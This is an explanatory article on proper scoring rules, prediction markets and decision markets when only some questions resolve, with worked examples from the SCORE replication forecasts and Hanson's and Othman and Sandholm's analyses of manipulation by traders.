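# Proper scoring rules and decision markets when only some questions ever resolve

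## What is a proper scoring rule, and when does a question go unresolved?

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain on Saturday. A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecast a number based on what happened, and that number can serve as a grade, a payment or a training signal. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than state the probability they believe. Brier proposed the best-known proper rule in 1950 for weather forecasts, and economists, risk analysts and forecasting websites have since adopted rules of the same family.

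Every proper scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the forecast with, but many questions never produce one, or produce it too late to be useful. The same problem affects prediction markets, where many people bet on one question, and decision markets, where forecasts of each possible action's results help someone choose which action to take. It also affects the training of language models on forecasts of real events.

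### Scoring a single forecast

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. The forecaster, who may be a person, a trader or a model, reports a probability p of yes. The outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the score is S(p, y). The forecaster's actual belief may be some other number, q. By their own lights, the expected score from reporting p is

S(p; q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0),

which weights each possible score by the probability that the forecaster gives it. A rule is proper if, for every belief q, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose journal version of 2007 became the standard reference, trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. The word "strictly"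 matters. As Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out, paying a flat $5 for any forecast at all is proper, since honesty does as well as anything else, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so p for yes and 1 − p for no. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the forecaster should report 1 instead of 0.7.

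The Brier or quadratic rule repairs this by squaring the error:

S(p, y) = −(y − p)².

The minus sign makes higher scores better. Many users drop it and aim for a low number, as in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the guide to a public forecasting site, which describes the score as the squared error of a probabilistic forecast. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected score is

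−0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p².

Its derivative with respect to p is 1.4(1 − p) − 0.6p = 1.4 − 2p. This is zero at p = 0.7, which is a maximum because the second derivative is −2. For any belief q, the derivative is 2(q − p), so the best report is q.

The logarithmic rule scores a report of p as ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7, the derivative of the expected score is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is again zero at p = 0.7. This forecaster's expected scores for four possible reports are as follows.

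| Report | Probability given to the outcome (improper) | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

The last row shows the main practical difference between the two proper rules. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so one confident mistake can outweigh any number of good forecasts, while a Brier score on a yes-or-no question never falls below −1. The Brier column also shows how weak the incentive is to avoid small misreports. Reporting p instead of q lowers the expected score by exactly (p − q)², so a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.75 loses 0.0025 in expectation.

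Any other interest the forecaster has can easily outweigh a loss that small. The standard theory assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a hiring committee whose members estimate how likely each candidate is to accept an offer. Under the usual scoring rules, a member who favours one candidate has a reason to misstate the odds for the others. Boutilier shows that a payment that offsets the member's stake in the decision can make honesty optimal again, if whoever sets the payment knows that stake. A forecaster who dislikes risk may also misreport to get a lower but steadier payment.

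### The general form

The Brier and logarithmic rules are two members of a large family, and one construction generates all of it. Take a convex function g of the forecast, meaning a curve that lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Then the rule

S(p, y) = g(p) − g′(p)·p + g′(p)(y)

is proper, and it is strictly proper if g is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. In this general form p stands for the full list of probabilities, one per possible outcome, g′(p) is the slope of g at p (any supporting slope will do where g has a kink), and g′(p)(y) is the component of that slope belonging to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery prove the converse as well: every proper rule has this form for some convex g, apart from technical conditions on infinite scores. McCarthy had characterized the case of finitely many outcomes in 1956, according to the historical sketch in *Proper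 scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

For a yes-or-no question, the formula becomes S(p, y) = g(p) + g′(p)·(y − p), the equation of the tangent to g at p. A forecaster who reports p selects this tangent, and their expected score is its height at their true belief q. The tangent at q touches the curve there, and no other tangent passes above that point, so g(p) + g′(p)·(q − p) ≤ g(q). The Brier rule comes from g(p) = p² − p, and the logarithmic rule from g(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy.

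A convex curve with straight stretches gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. In *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, Wang and Yu (2026) describe a traveller who must either ride, which is worth 4 in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. Walking is better as long as the probability of snow is below 3/4. If the forecaster is paid whatever the traveller's choice turns out to be worth, an honest report is optimal, but so is any other report on the same side of 3/4, because it leads to the same choice and therefore the same payment. The rule elicits only what the decision requires, which is whether the probability is above or below 3/4. The forecast influences the traveller's choice, but this doesn't interfere with the scoring, because everyone can see whether it snowed whichever option the traveller took.

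### Many forecasters and one market

Scoring people separately leaves the sponsor with a pile of differing forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson's remedy was to let them all edit the same one. In a market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out, the market opens with some initial forecast and anyone may replace the current number with their own. A trader who moves it from p₀ to p₁ receives

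S(p₁, y) − S(p₀, y)

once the outcome is known. The second term is out of the trader's hands, so subtracting it does not alter which report is best, and the payment is proper whenever S is.

Suppose a market under the Brier rule opens at 0.5, one trader moves it to 0.7 and a second moves it back to 0.6. If the answer is yes, the first gains 0.16 and the second loses 0.07. If the answer is no, the first loses 0.24 and the second gains 0.13. The intermediate report's score cancels from the total, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the opening one, and the subsidy is predictable however many people trade. The logarithmic version with n outcomes and a scale factor b costs the sponsor at most b · ln n if it opens with all outcomes equally likely.

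Traders usually encounter the logarithmic scoring rule as a market where they buy and sell shares. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studies AI agents trading in such a market. Each trader starts with £1000 and buys or sells Yes and No shares at prices that depend on how many are outstanding. A risk-neutral trader who considers only the current round will trade until the Yes price equals their own probability of yes.

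Economists call a trader myopic if they consider only the score of the report they are now making, and a market is myopically incentive compatible if honesty is best for such a trader. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, note that if everyone trades only once, an honest report is the best move whatever the others do. But a trader who can trade again may do better by misleading the others and correcting them afterwards.

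For example, suppose an event will happen if and only if two fair coins have both landed heads. Alice has seen the first coin and Bob the second, and the market opens at 0.25 under the Brier rule. Alice's coin shows tails, so she knows the event is impossible. If she honestly moves the forecast to 0, she earns 0.0625 and Bob has nothing to add. If she instead moves it to 0.5, as she would if she had seen heads and reported honestly, she loses 0.1875. Bob believes her, and half the time his own coin shows heads and he moves the forecast to 1. Alice then moves it back to 0 and gains 1 point. Her average profit is 0.3125, five times what she would have earned by reporting honestly.

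Bob may see this coming and trust her less, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found that, in the logarithmic case, whether honest trading is an equilibrium depends on how the traders' information is related. It is not an equilibrium when their signals are independent, as votes in an election might be, and the outcome depends on all of them. But if the truth is already fixed and each trader has a separate noisy clue to it, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium. Their example is a batch of goods made from either good or poor materials, where each buyer knows only whether their own item broke. Traders may therefore have reason to bluff in some markets but not in others, and a claim that a market is proper normally means only that honesty is best for a myopic trader.

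### Four ways for a question to stay open

All of this assumes that someone eventually learns the outcome y. A question resolves when someone observes its outcome and can score the forecast. We write r for the probability that a question ever resolves. In the textbook theory, r is 1, but in practice it is often much lower.

A question can go unresolved even though it has an answer, because nobody pays to find it out. In the SCORE program, as Wang and Yu describe it, hundreds of researchers forecast whether 3,000 published studies would replicate, though only a small fraction of the studies would ever be tested. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes a surrogate scoring rule as a partial substitute for the missing tests. The rule uses all the participants' forecasts across many questions to estimate a stand-in for each answer, along with the stand-in's error rates. Under the method's assumptions,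 a participant's average score approaches the Brier score that the real answers would have given. The scores depend heavily on those assumptions because the stand-in comes from the forecasters themselves instead of a replication.

Other questions depend on a condition that is never met. A committee asks how likely it is that Ms A, if hired, will still be with the firm in three years, and then hires Mr B. Nobody can then find out, at any price, whether Ms A would have stayed. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a format for such questions, in which users make one forecast for if a "parent" question resolves yes and another for if it resolves no. One of its examples asks for forecasts both if SpaceX reaches orbit and if it does not. Whichever happens, the other branch has no observable outcome. Decision markets consist entirely of such branches, one for each action.

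Other questions have deadlines years ahead. Metaculus offers, as a model of clear wording, a question about how the United States will score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The question will probably resolve, but a forecaster who answers it now will wait decades to be scored, and anyone who wants to pay forecasters or train a model this year must do so without that score. For them, the relevant r is the chance that the question resolves by the date they need the score.

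Ambiguous wording can also make a question hard to resolve. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that, as the date approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling or even as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle the dispute. Careful drafting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that many Metaculus questions still resolve as ambiguous even though moderators review each one before it goes live. Metaculus's competition rules include a provision for questions that it annuls or declares ambiguous.

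When only some of a set of questions resolve, it is important to ask whether chance, the answer or the forecast itself decides which ones do. A funder with money for a hundred replications might draw the studies by lot, or might pick the ones that forecasters thought least likely to hold up. A hiring committee that asks for forecasts about its candidates presumably means to follow them, so the forecasts affect which questions resolve. The answer can matter too. A question about whether something will happen before 2050 can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but it cannot resolve no until 2050. And the bet on cultured meat probably wouldn't have needed an arbiter if no restaurant anywhere had come close to selling it.

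## Why does honesty stay optimal when questions are resolved at random?

Suppose a sponsor collects forecasts on a thousand questions, then draws lots to choose fifty that it will pay someone to investigate. Although each forecaster knows that nobody will check most of their answers, the report with the highest expected score is the same as if every question resolved. A short calculation shows why, and also gives the best report when the draw favours one answer over another.

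### The expected score of a question that may not resolve

Let q(k) be the probability that the forecaster gives to answer k, and let r(k) be the probability that the question resolves if k is the true answer. A resolved question pays S(p, k), where S is a strictly proper scoring rule and p is the report. An unresolved question pays a constant c, which is often zero. The forecaster's expected payment is

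Σ q(k) r(k) S(p, k) + (1 − R) c,

where the sum runs over all the answers, and R = Σ q(k) r(k) is the overall chance that the question resolves. The report has no effect on the second term, so the forecaster needs to maximize only the first. Dividing the first term by R does not change which report is best, and it turns the weights into q(k) r(k)/R, which add up to 1. The forecaster therefore has the same problem as someone who believes these weights are the probabilities of the answers, and whose question always resolves. Because S is strictly proper, the best report is

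p(k) = q(k) r(k) / R.

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of answer k given that the question resolves. A score that pays only on resolved questions elicits that conditional probability, even if the sponsor wanted the unconditional one.

When r(k) has the same value r for every answer, R equals r, the two cancel, and the best report is q. This holds for any r above zero. At zero, the forecaster receives c whatever they report, so an honest report is no better than any other. Ruberry (2013), in the doctoral thesis *Prediction Markets*, remarks that methods that are not strictly proper need serious justification.

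Take the forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.7, under the Brier rule. If the question resolves with probability 0.1 whichever answer is true, the expected score is

−0.1 × [0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²].

Its derivative is 0.2(0.7 − p), so the best report is still 0.7. If the question instead resolves with probability 0.5 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, the weight on yes is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the weight on no is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The best report is then 0.35/0.38, or about 0.921. The table adds three more cases for the same belief.

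| Chance of resolving if yes | Chance of resolving if no | Best report for a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.921 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.921 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.000 |

For a given belief, the best report depends only on the ratio between the chance that a yes resolves and the chance that a no does. A belief of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3 in favour of yes. If a yes is five times as likely to resolve as a no, the best report has odds of 35 to 3, whether the two chances are 0.5 and 0.1 or 0.05 and 0.01. Checking only one question in a hundred therefore doesn't distort the best report by itself. But a sponsor who checks half the questions will distort it if a yes is easier to confirm than a no.

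The result carries over to a market scoring rule if traders gain or lose nothing when the question doesn't resolve. A common r multiplies every expected profit by the same factor, including the profit from bluffing, so random resolution makes bluffing no more or less attractive relative to honesty. Alice, who gained five times as much by misleading Bob as by reporting honestly, would still expect to gain five times as much if her market had a one-in-ten chance of resolving.

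### What must be independent of what

For the honest report to remain best, the chance of resolution must meet two conditions. Given everything the forecaster knows when they report, it must be the same for every answer they consider possible, and it must not depend on what they report. The first condition holds exactly when learning only that the question will resolve would give the forecaster no reason to change their probability.

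A lottery over the questions meets the condition because the draw doesn't depend on the answers or the reports. The sponsor can also choose which questions to resolve based on any feature of the question that the forecaster knows, because the forecaster's probability already accounts for that feature.

For example, suppose half the studies in a field are large and half are small, and that 70 per cent of the large ones would replicate but only 30 per cent of the small ones. A funder who is suspicious of small studies tests 30 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the large ones. A forecaster who knows only a study's size does best by reporting their true belief, 0.7 or 0.3, because the funder chooses at random among studies of the same size. A forecaster who cannot see the size believes the probability is 0.5 but does best by reporting 0.4, because most of the tested studies are small and only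 40 per cent of the tested studies replicate.

The condition fails when whoever chooses the questions knows something relevant that the forecaster does not. Suppose the question is whether a restaurant's kitchen breaks the hygiene rules, and the forecaster thinks the probability is 0.2. An inspector visits some kitchens at random but also follows up tips from staff, and so reaches 60 per cent of the kitchens that break the rules and 10 per cent of the others. The weight on yes is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the weight on no is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the best report is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, three times the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who had seen the same tips would already have revised their probability for each kitchen, and would learn nothing more from the inspector's choice.

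The r(k) in the formula is the forecaster's own estimate. A forecaster who doesn't know about the tips and thinks all the visits are random will honestly report 0.2. Their incentives are sound, but their record will look poor, since about 60 per cent of inspected kitchens will be breaking the rules. If they adjust their forecasts over the years to get better scores, they will drift towards 0.6 without understanding why. So even when forecasters believe that questions are resolved at random, whether this is true affects how their accuracy should be judged and what they learn from their scores.

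### Correcting for uneven resolution

If the sponsor knows r(k), it can fix this by paying S(p, k)/r(k) instead of S(p, k) when the question resolves with answer k. The forecaster receives this amount with probability q(k)r(k), so the r(k) cancels, and the expected payment is Σ q(k) S(p, k) plus a constant. Decision markets use the same method, called inverse-probability weighting, with the probability of each action in place of r(k). In the case with chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the sponsor would double the score after a yes and multiply it by ten after a no, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 should then report 0.7.

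The sponsor could instead leave the payments alone and correct the reports. Dividing the reported 0.921 by 0.5 and the remaining 0.079 by 0.1, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives back 0.7. Both methods work only if the forecaster and the sponsor agree on the ratio of the chances. If the sponsor divides the payment by 0.1 after a no but the forecaster thinks the true chance is 0.2, the no answers count double, and the best report drops from 0.7 to 0.54. A sponsor who plans to use unequal chances therefore has good reason to fix them in advance and publish them.

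No correction is possible if r(k) is zero for some answer the forecaster thinks possible. In the last row of the table, a no never resolves, so every forecaster who gives yes any chance has the same best report of 1. The sponsor can't divide by zero, and can't work back from the reports either, because people who believe 0.1 report the same number as people who believe 0.9. A question about whether something will happen before 2050 can resolve early only as yes, so it has this problem if the scores are settled in 2030. A training set cut off at a date can have the same gap. With three or more possible answers, the resolved questions can still elicit the relative probabilities of the answers that can resolve, but they provide no information about the one that can't.

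The correction still works in principle when the chance of resolution is small but positive, but it requires very large multipliers. If a "no" resolves one time in a thousand, the sponsor must multiply its score by a thousand, and a small error in the estimated chance becomes a large error in the payment.

### Small chances and small stakes

The size of r does not change which report is best, but it does change how much better that report is than the others. Under the Brier rule, a misreport raises the expected penalty by r(p − q)², which is r times the already small increase for a question that always resolves. If the question resolves one time in ten, saying 0.75 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.00025. Any outside interest in the forecast, such as an author's wish to see their own paper rated highly, does not shrink with r, so it becomes relatively stronger as r falls.

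Random resolution also shrinks the reward for effort. Suppose the sponsor pays $100 per Brier point, and a forecaster who starts at 0.5 can read a paper carefully and end up at 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Reading it raises their expected score from −0.25 to −0.16, which is worth $9 if the question is sure to resolve, but only 30 cents if it has a one-in-thirty chance of resolving. A forecaster who values the time this takes at $5 will read the paper in the first case, but in the second will skip it and report 0.5, which is honest but of little use to the sponsor.

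Multiplying every payment by 1/r, the same correction as before, restores the original stakes. At $3,000 per Brier point, the reading is again worth $9 on average, although a forecaster who dislikes risk may value a rare large payment less than a regular small one. Multiplying the scores for all answers by the same number doesn't change the best report, so when the chances of resolution are equal, the sponsor can leave out the correction without making anyone less honest.

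Because the payments are scaled up, random resolution reduces the cost of finding answers but not the expected cost of rewarding forecasters. If a sponsor offers an expected reward of w on each of N questions, and finding one answer costs C, the expected total is N(w + rC). With a thousand questions, an expected reward of $10 for each and a cost of $500 per answer, checking every question costs $510,000, while checking one in fifty costs $20,000. Rewards account for $10,000 of the smaller total, and lowering r further would not reduce that amount.

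### Three thousand claims and a few dozen answers

Replication Markets, one of the forecasting teams in SCORE, tried this on a large scale. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded SCORE to rate the reliability of published social science. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, includes the plan that the team registered before it began.

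A separate team sampled the 3,000 claims and was also to decide which ones to test. Before the project began, Dreber (2019) told forecasters in *You are invited to join Replication Markets* that this team would choose about 200 at random. The registered plan divides these into about 100 direct replications, or 3.3 per cent of the claims, and about 100 checks using existing data. At first, only the direct replications counted for the market. The forecasting team was not to learn which claims would be tested, so it could not pass that information on to the traders.

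The claims came up in monthly rounds of about 300. Each round opened with a week of surveys. The team paid the survey prizes without waiting for any replications, using the surrogate scoring method, which relies on other participants' forecasts. Two weeks of trading followed, in which each trader received 300 points to spend on Yes and No shares. A Yes share paid one point if the other team tested the claim and found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and a No share paid one point if the test found no such effect. If nobody tested the claim, both shares paid nothing.

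Shares in a claim that was never tested paid nothing on either side, so even a trader who was certain that a claim would replicate had only a 1-in-30 chance of collecting. If traders could have kept their unspent points, nobody would have had a reason to buy at a price above 1/30. But points left over when the market closed were lost, so traders only had to compare Yes shares with No shares. Suppose a claim has probability r of being tested, a trader believes it would replicate with probability q, and a Yes share costs m. One point spent on Yes then returns rq/m on average, and one point spent on No returns r(1 − q)/(1 − m). The r cancels when the two are compared, so Yes returns more exactly when q is greater than m. Traders should therefore buy whichever side they think the market has underpriced, just as they would if every claim were going to be tested.

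The r cancels only within a single claim. With 300 points to spread over 300 claims, a trader should also favour the claims most likely to be tested. If they suspect that one claim is twice as likely to be tested as another, they should trade the second only if its price is much further off. This would not make anybody misstate a probability, but it could leave some prices uncorrected. The team planned to look for this behaviour by comparing the actual choices of claims for replication with answers to a survey question about whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be chosen. In February 2020 it dropped the question and the tests that relied on it. The registered plan also included comparing how many shares traders held in tested and untested claims.

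The plan set aside $900 in market prizes for each claim that resolved, and the team expected ten to resolve in each round. That made $9,000 a round, or an average of $30 per listed claim. Traders shared the money in proportion to the points they earned. This departs slightly from a textbook scoring rule, because the value of a point depends on how many points everyone else wins. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, count 217 people who traded in a preliminary round about overall replication rates. If the same number had shared the later prizes equally, each would have expected about 14 cents per claim, which is little incentive to read a paper. From the sixth round, the team also counted replications that used existing data and lowered the prize to $750 per resolved claim.

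The pandemic delayed the replications, and the main results appeared only in April 2026. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 49.3 per cent of 164 papers replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. They also show that the selection was less random than promised in the invitation, because the programme drew papers at random but then had to find research teams with the interest, skill and equipment to replicate them. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up about 25 per cent of the eligible papers and 35 per cent of the finished replications, while the shares of education and political science fell.

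Much of this departure from a lottery probably did little harm to the incentives. Anyone could see whether a paper was in psychology, and could usually tell whether it would be cheap to repeat, so selection on these features passes the test. It is harder to rule out two ways in which the answer could have affected resolution. Some teams may have volunteered because they privately doubted a particular result, and the 34 unfinished attempts might have replicated at a different rate from the finished ones. If claims that would replicate were one and a half times as likely to produce a finished test, a forecaster who gave a claim a 0.5 chance of replicating would have done best to report 0.6. Tyner and colleagues point out that the hard-to-repeat studies could be more replicable than the rest, less replicable or about the same. In any case, forecasters who believed the organisers in 2019 had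 reason to be honest. Non-random selection does, however, cast doubt on whether the tested claims are a fair guide to the accuracy of the forecasts for the others.

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked the forecasts against 37 high-powered replications, just over 1 per cent of the 3,000. They also checked forecasts from repliCATS, a second team whose participants discussed the claims in structured groups. The table compares their figures with Gordon's for four earlier projects, which had replication results for all 103 findings. A forecast counts as correct if it was on the right side of 50 per cent.

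| Forecasts | Findings with a known result | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier markets | 103 of 103 | 73% |
| Earlier surveys | 103 of 103 | 66% |
| Replication Markets | 37 of about 3,000 | 73% (range 68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 37 of about 3,000 | 68% (range 59–78%) |

For both SCORE teams, a randomly chosen claim that replicated had about a 76 per cent chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So forecasters whose claims had roughly a 1-in-30 chance of resolving did about as well as those whose claims were certain to resolve. This is consistent with the theory, but the evidence is weak because the projects had different claims and participants, and with only 37 results the sampling error on a figure of 73 per cent is about 14 points either way. When r is low, the sponsor learns little about how good the forecasts are,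 and larger payments don't change that.

Questions about the whole set of claims avoid this difficulty, because they resolve as long as there are some replications to count. Before the first round, 226 people forecast the overall replication rate in SCORE. Gordon and colleagues report an average answer of 49 per cent, almost exactly the rate the programme later found across papers. The participants did less well when forecasting differences between years and disciplines. They expected the rate to rise from 43 per cent for papers published in 2009 and 2010 to 55 per cent for those from 2017 and 2018, and to be much higher in economics than in psychology and education. Tyner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between years or between disciplines, although with only 13 education papers and 24 in economics they could easily have missed one.

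Other SCORE results suggest that people can do this task moderately well and that it is not easy to automate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2025), a study of claims from COVID-19 preprints, found that both beginners and more experienced participants had some ability to beat chance, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that none of the programme's three automated methods could consistently predict which claims would replicate.

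### Checking a researcher's conclusions by lot

A question can be settled by a person's judgement instead of an experiment. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Gooen and Lagerros describe a trial in which two groups of forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a generalist researcher, would conclude about the accuracy of various historical claims. One group came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments, and the other from Positly, a website for hiring online workers. After the groups made their predictions, the organisers drew a random subset of the claims for her to evaluate.

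This is closer to the textbook case than SCORE was, because the organisers controlled the draw and had no laboratories to recruit, so little could stop a chosen claim from being evaluated. They argue that because they can make the chance of evaluation as low as they like, the amount of research they can cover no longer depends on Van Nostrand's time. Lowering the chance doesn't change which report is best, so the argument is correct in that respect. But at a chance of 1 in 100, a thousand claims would yield only about ten evaluations, which is too few to show whether the forecasters are any good. The reward for each evaluated claim would also have to be a hundred times what it would be if every claim were evaluated, to give forecasters the same incentive to think about each one.

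The forecasts are also limited by the accuracy of the judgement they predict. A forecaster who thinks a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, but a 60 per cent chance of convincing Van Nostrand, should report 0.6. SCORE has a milder version of this problem, since a finding can replicate and still have the wrong explanation. The random draw also helps only if the researcher finishes checking the claims selected. If Van Nostrand set aside the claims that proved hard to check, and false claims were harder to check than true ones, the answers would again influence which questions resolved.

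## What goes wrong when the forecasts decide which question resolves?

Forecasters can't influence a lottery, so they have no reason to misreport even if nobody will check most of their answers. But when someone uses the forecasts to choose an action, the forecasts also determine which of them will be scored. A forecaster can then misstate one probability so as to be paid for a different forecast.

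### Hanson's called-off bets

In *Policy Markets*, a web page dated 25 April 1996, Hanson asked how voters could find out whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more likely. He proposed running two betting markets on whether the United States would go to war. The organiser would call off every bet in one market if Clinton lost, and every bet in the other if he won. The two prices would then estimate the probability of war with and without Clinton, and voters could compare them.

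Hanson also described a way to do this without refunds. One asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and there is a war, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not there is a war. If traders will swap one unit of the first for 0.2 units of the second, they put the probability of war under Clinton at 20 per cent. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, so nobody gains or loses from the swap.

By 1999 Hanson was presenting such markets as a rival to policy advice in general. In an October talk, *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) gave the expected level of crime under gun control as an example of what they could estimate, and he published an article of the same name that year. Chen and colleagues describe his design, which has one prediction market for each possible action. The decision maker chooses an action after seeing the final prices, the market for that action pays out, and the others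 are void. The most obvious decision rule is to take the action with the highest forecast chance of success.

In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson says the proposal combines two old ideas, that speculative markets are good at gathering information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a decision. He adds that organisations were reluctant to try it because their decision making is usually political, and that trials have begun only in the last few years.

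Calling off bets causes a problem when the decision maker follows the prices, even though it seems fair that nobody wins or loses money on something that never happened. In the election example it is probably harmless, because few voters would choose a president by looking at a betting price.

### Solar or wind

Chen and colleagues describe a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and will choose whichever has the higher final price. Only one trader has yet to trade.

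| Investment | Market's probability of profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The market uses a quadratic score. A report that gave probability p to the actual outcome scores

2p − [p² + (1 − p)²],

which equals 1 − 2(1 − p)². This is the Brier score doubled, plus one, so it is strictly proper for an ordinary question. As in any market scoring rule, the trader receives the difference between the score of the new forecast and the score of the old one.

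If the trader is honest, they lower the solar price from 2/3 to 1/3 and leave wind at 2/5. Wind now has the higher price, so the company invests in wind and voids the solar market. The trader earns nothing for their large and valuable correction to the solar price, and nothing on wind because they didn't change that price.

Now suppose the trader lowers solar to 1/3 but also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company invests in solar. If solar makes a profit, the new forecast scores 1/9 and the old one would have scored 7/9, so the trader loses 2/3. If solar makes a loss, the two scores change places and the trader gains 2/3. Since the trader believes the probability of profit is 1/3, their expected payment is

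(1/3)(−2/3) + (2/3)(2/3) = 2/9.

The trader loses nothing by giving a false forecast for wind, because the company voids that market. The forecast didn't have to be zero, since any price below 1/3 would have made the company choose solar. The company ends up with an investment that its best-informed adviser thinks has a 33 per cent chance of making a profit, when it could have had one with a 40 per cent chance. It will also have trouble discovering this from its records, because it only ever scores the honest forecast.

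The trader in this example doesn't care whether the company builds solar panels or wind turbines, unlike the members of the hiring committee, who had favourite candidates. The problem also differs from decision selection bias, which Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. With that bias, even honest prices mislead because information arrives between the price and the decision.

The harm to the decision maker can be much larger than the trader's gain. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives the project a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time with developer A and 80 per cent with developer B. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. If the trader corrects A's price and pushes B's below 70, the manager hires A. By the trader's own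 estimates, this earns them only 0.01 points on average under the Brier rule, but lowers the project's chance of finishing on time by ten percentage points.

### Why no deterministic rule is strictly proper

Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse this problem, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They begin with a single forecaster who reports each action's chance of success. A decision rule is deterministic if the same report always leads to the same action. Their first theorem is that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule.

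A counting argument proves it. Suppose there are two actions and each reported probability must be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so there are nine possible reports. The payment depends on which action the decision maker takes, the probability the forecaster gave for that action, and whether it succeeds. There are only six combinations of an action and a probability, so at least two of the nine reports must lead to the same action and give it the same probability. These two reports differ only in the probability they give for the rejected action. They therefore earn the same payment whether or not the chosen action succeeds, and a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting the other.

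Making the payment also depend on the forecast for the rejected action doesn't help. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about that action, and either one's report would lead to the same decision. Only the outcome of the chosen action will be observed, and they agree about that, so they also agree about the expected payment for each report. At least one of them therefore has no financial reason to prefer their own report to the other's.

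Ties of this kind may do little damage, since a false forecast for an action that nobody takes is not necessarily harmful. The problem is more serious when a false report pays more than an honest one. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster believes that one action has a 0.5 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the forecaster by a logarithmic rule. Their figures match a score of 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

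If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better action, and the score is 1 + log₁₀ 0.5, or about 0.70, whether or not it succeeds. If the forecaster instead says that the better action has only a 0.1 chance, the decision maker takes the other one. The forecaster has reported 0.25 for that action, which is what they believe, so their expected score is

1 + 0.25 log₁₀ 0.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

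The lie raises the forecaster's expected score by about 0.06 and halves the decision maker's chance of success.

Proper scoring rules usually give an honest forecaster a higher expected score when the outcome is more predictable. For example, the expected score is higher for an action that will probably fail than for one with an even chance of success. The Brier and logarithmic rules are symmetric, meaning that they treat success and failure alike, so a forecaster with two actions to consider would rather be scored on the one whose probability of success is further from 0.5. This is the worse action whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric rule avoids this problem if the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast, although a weaker standard than strict properness is achievable for a lone forecaster.

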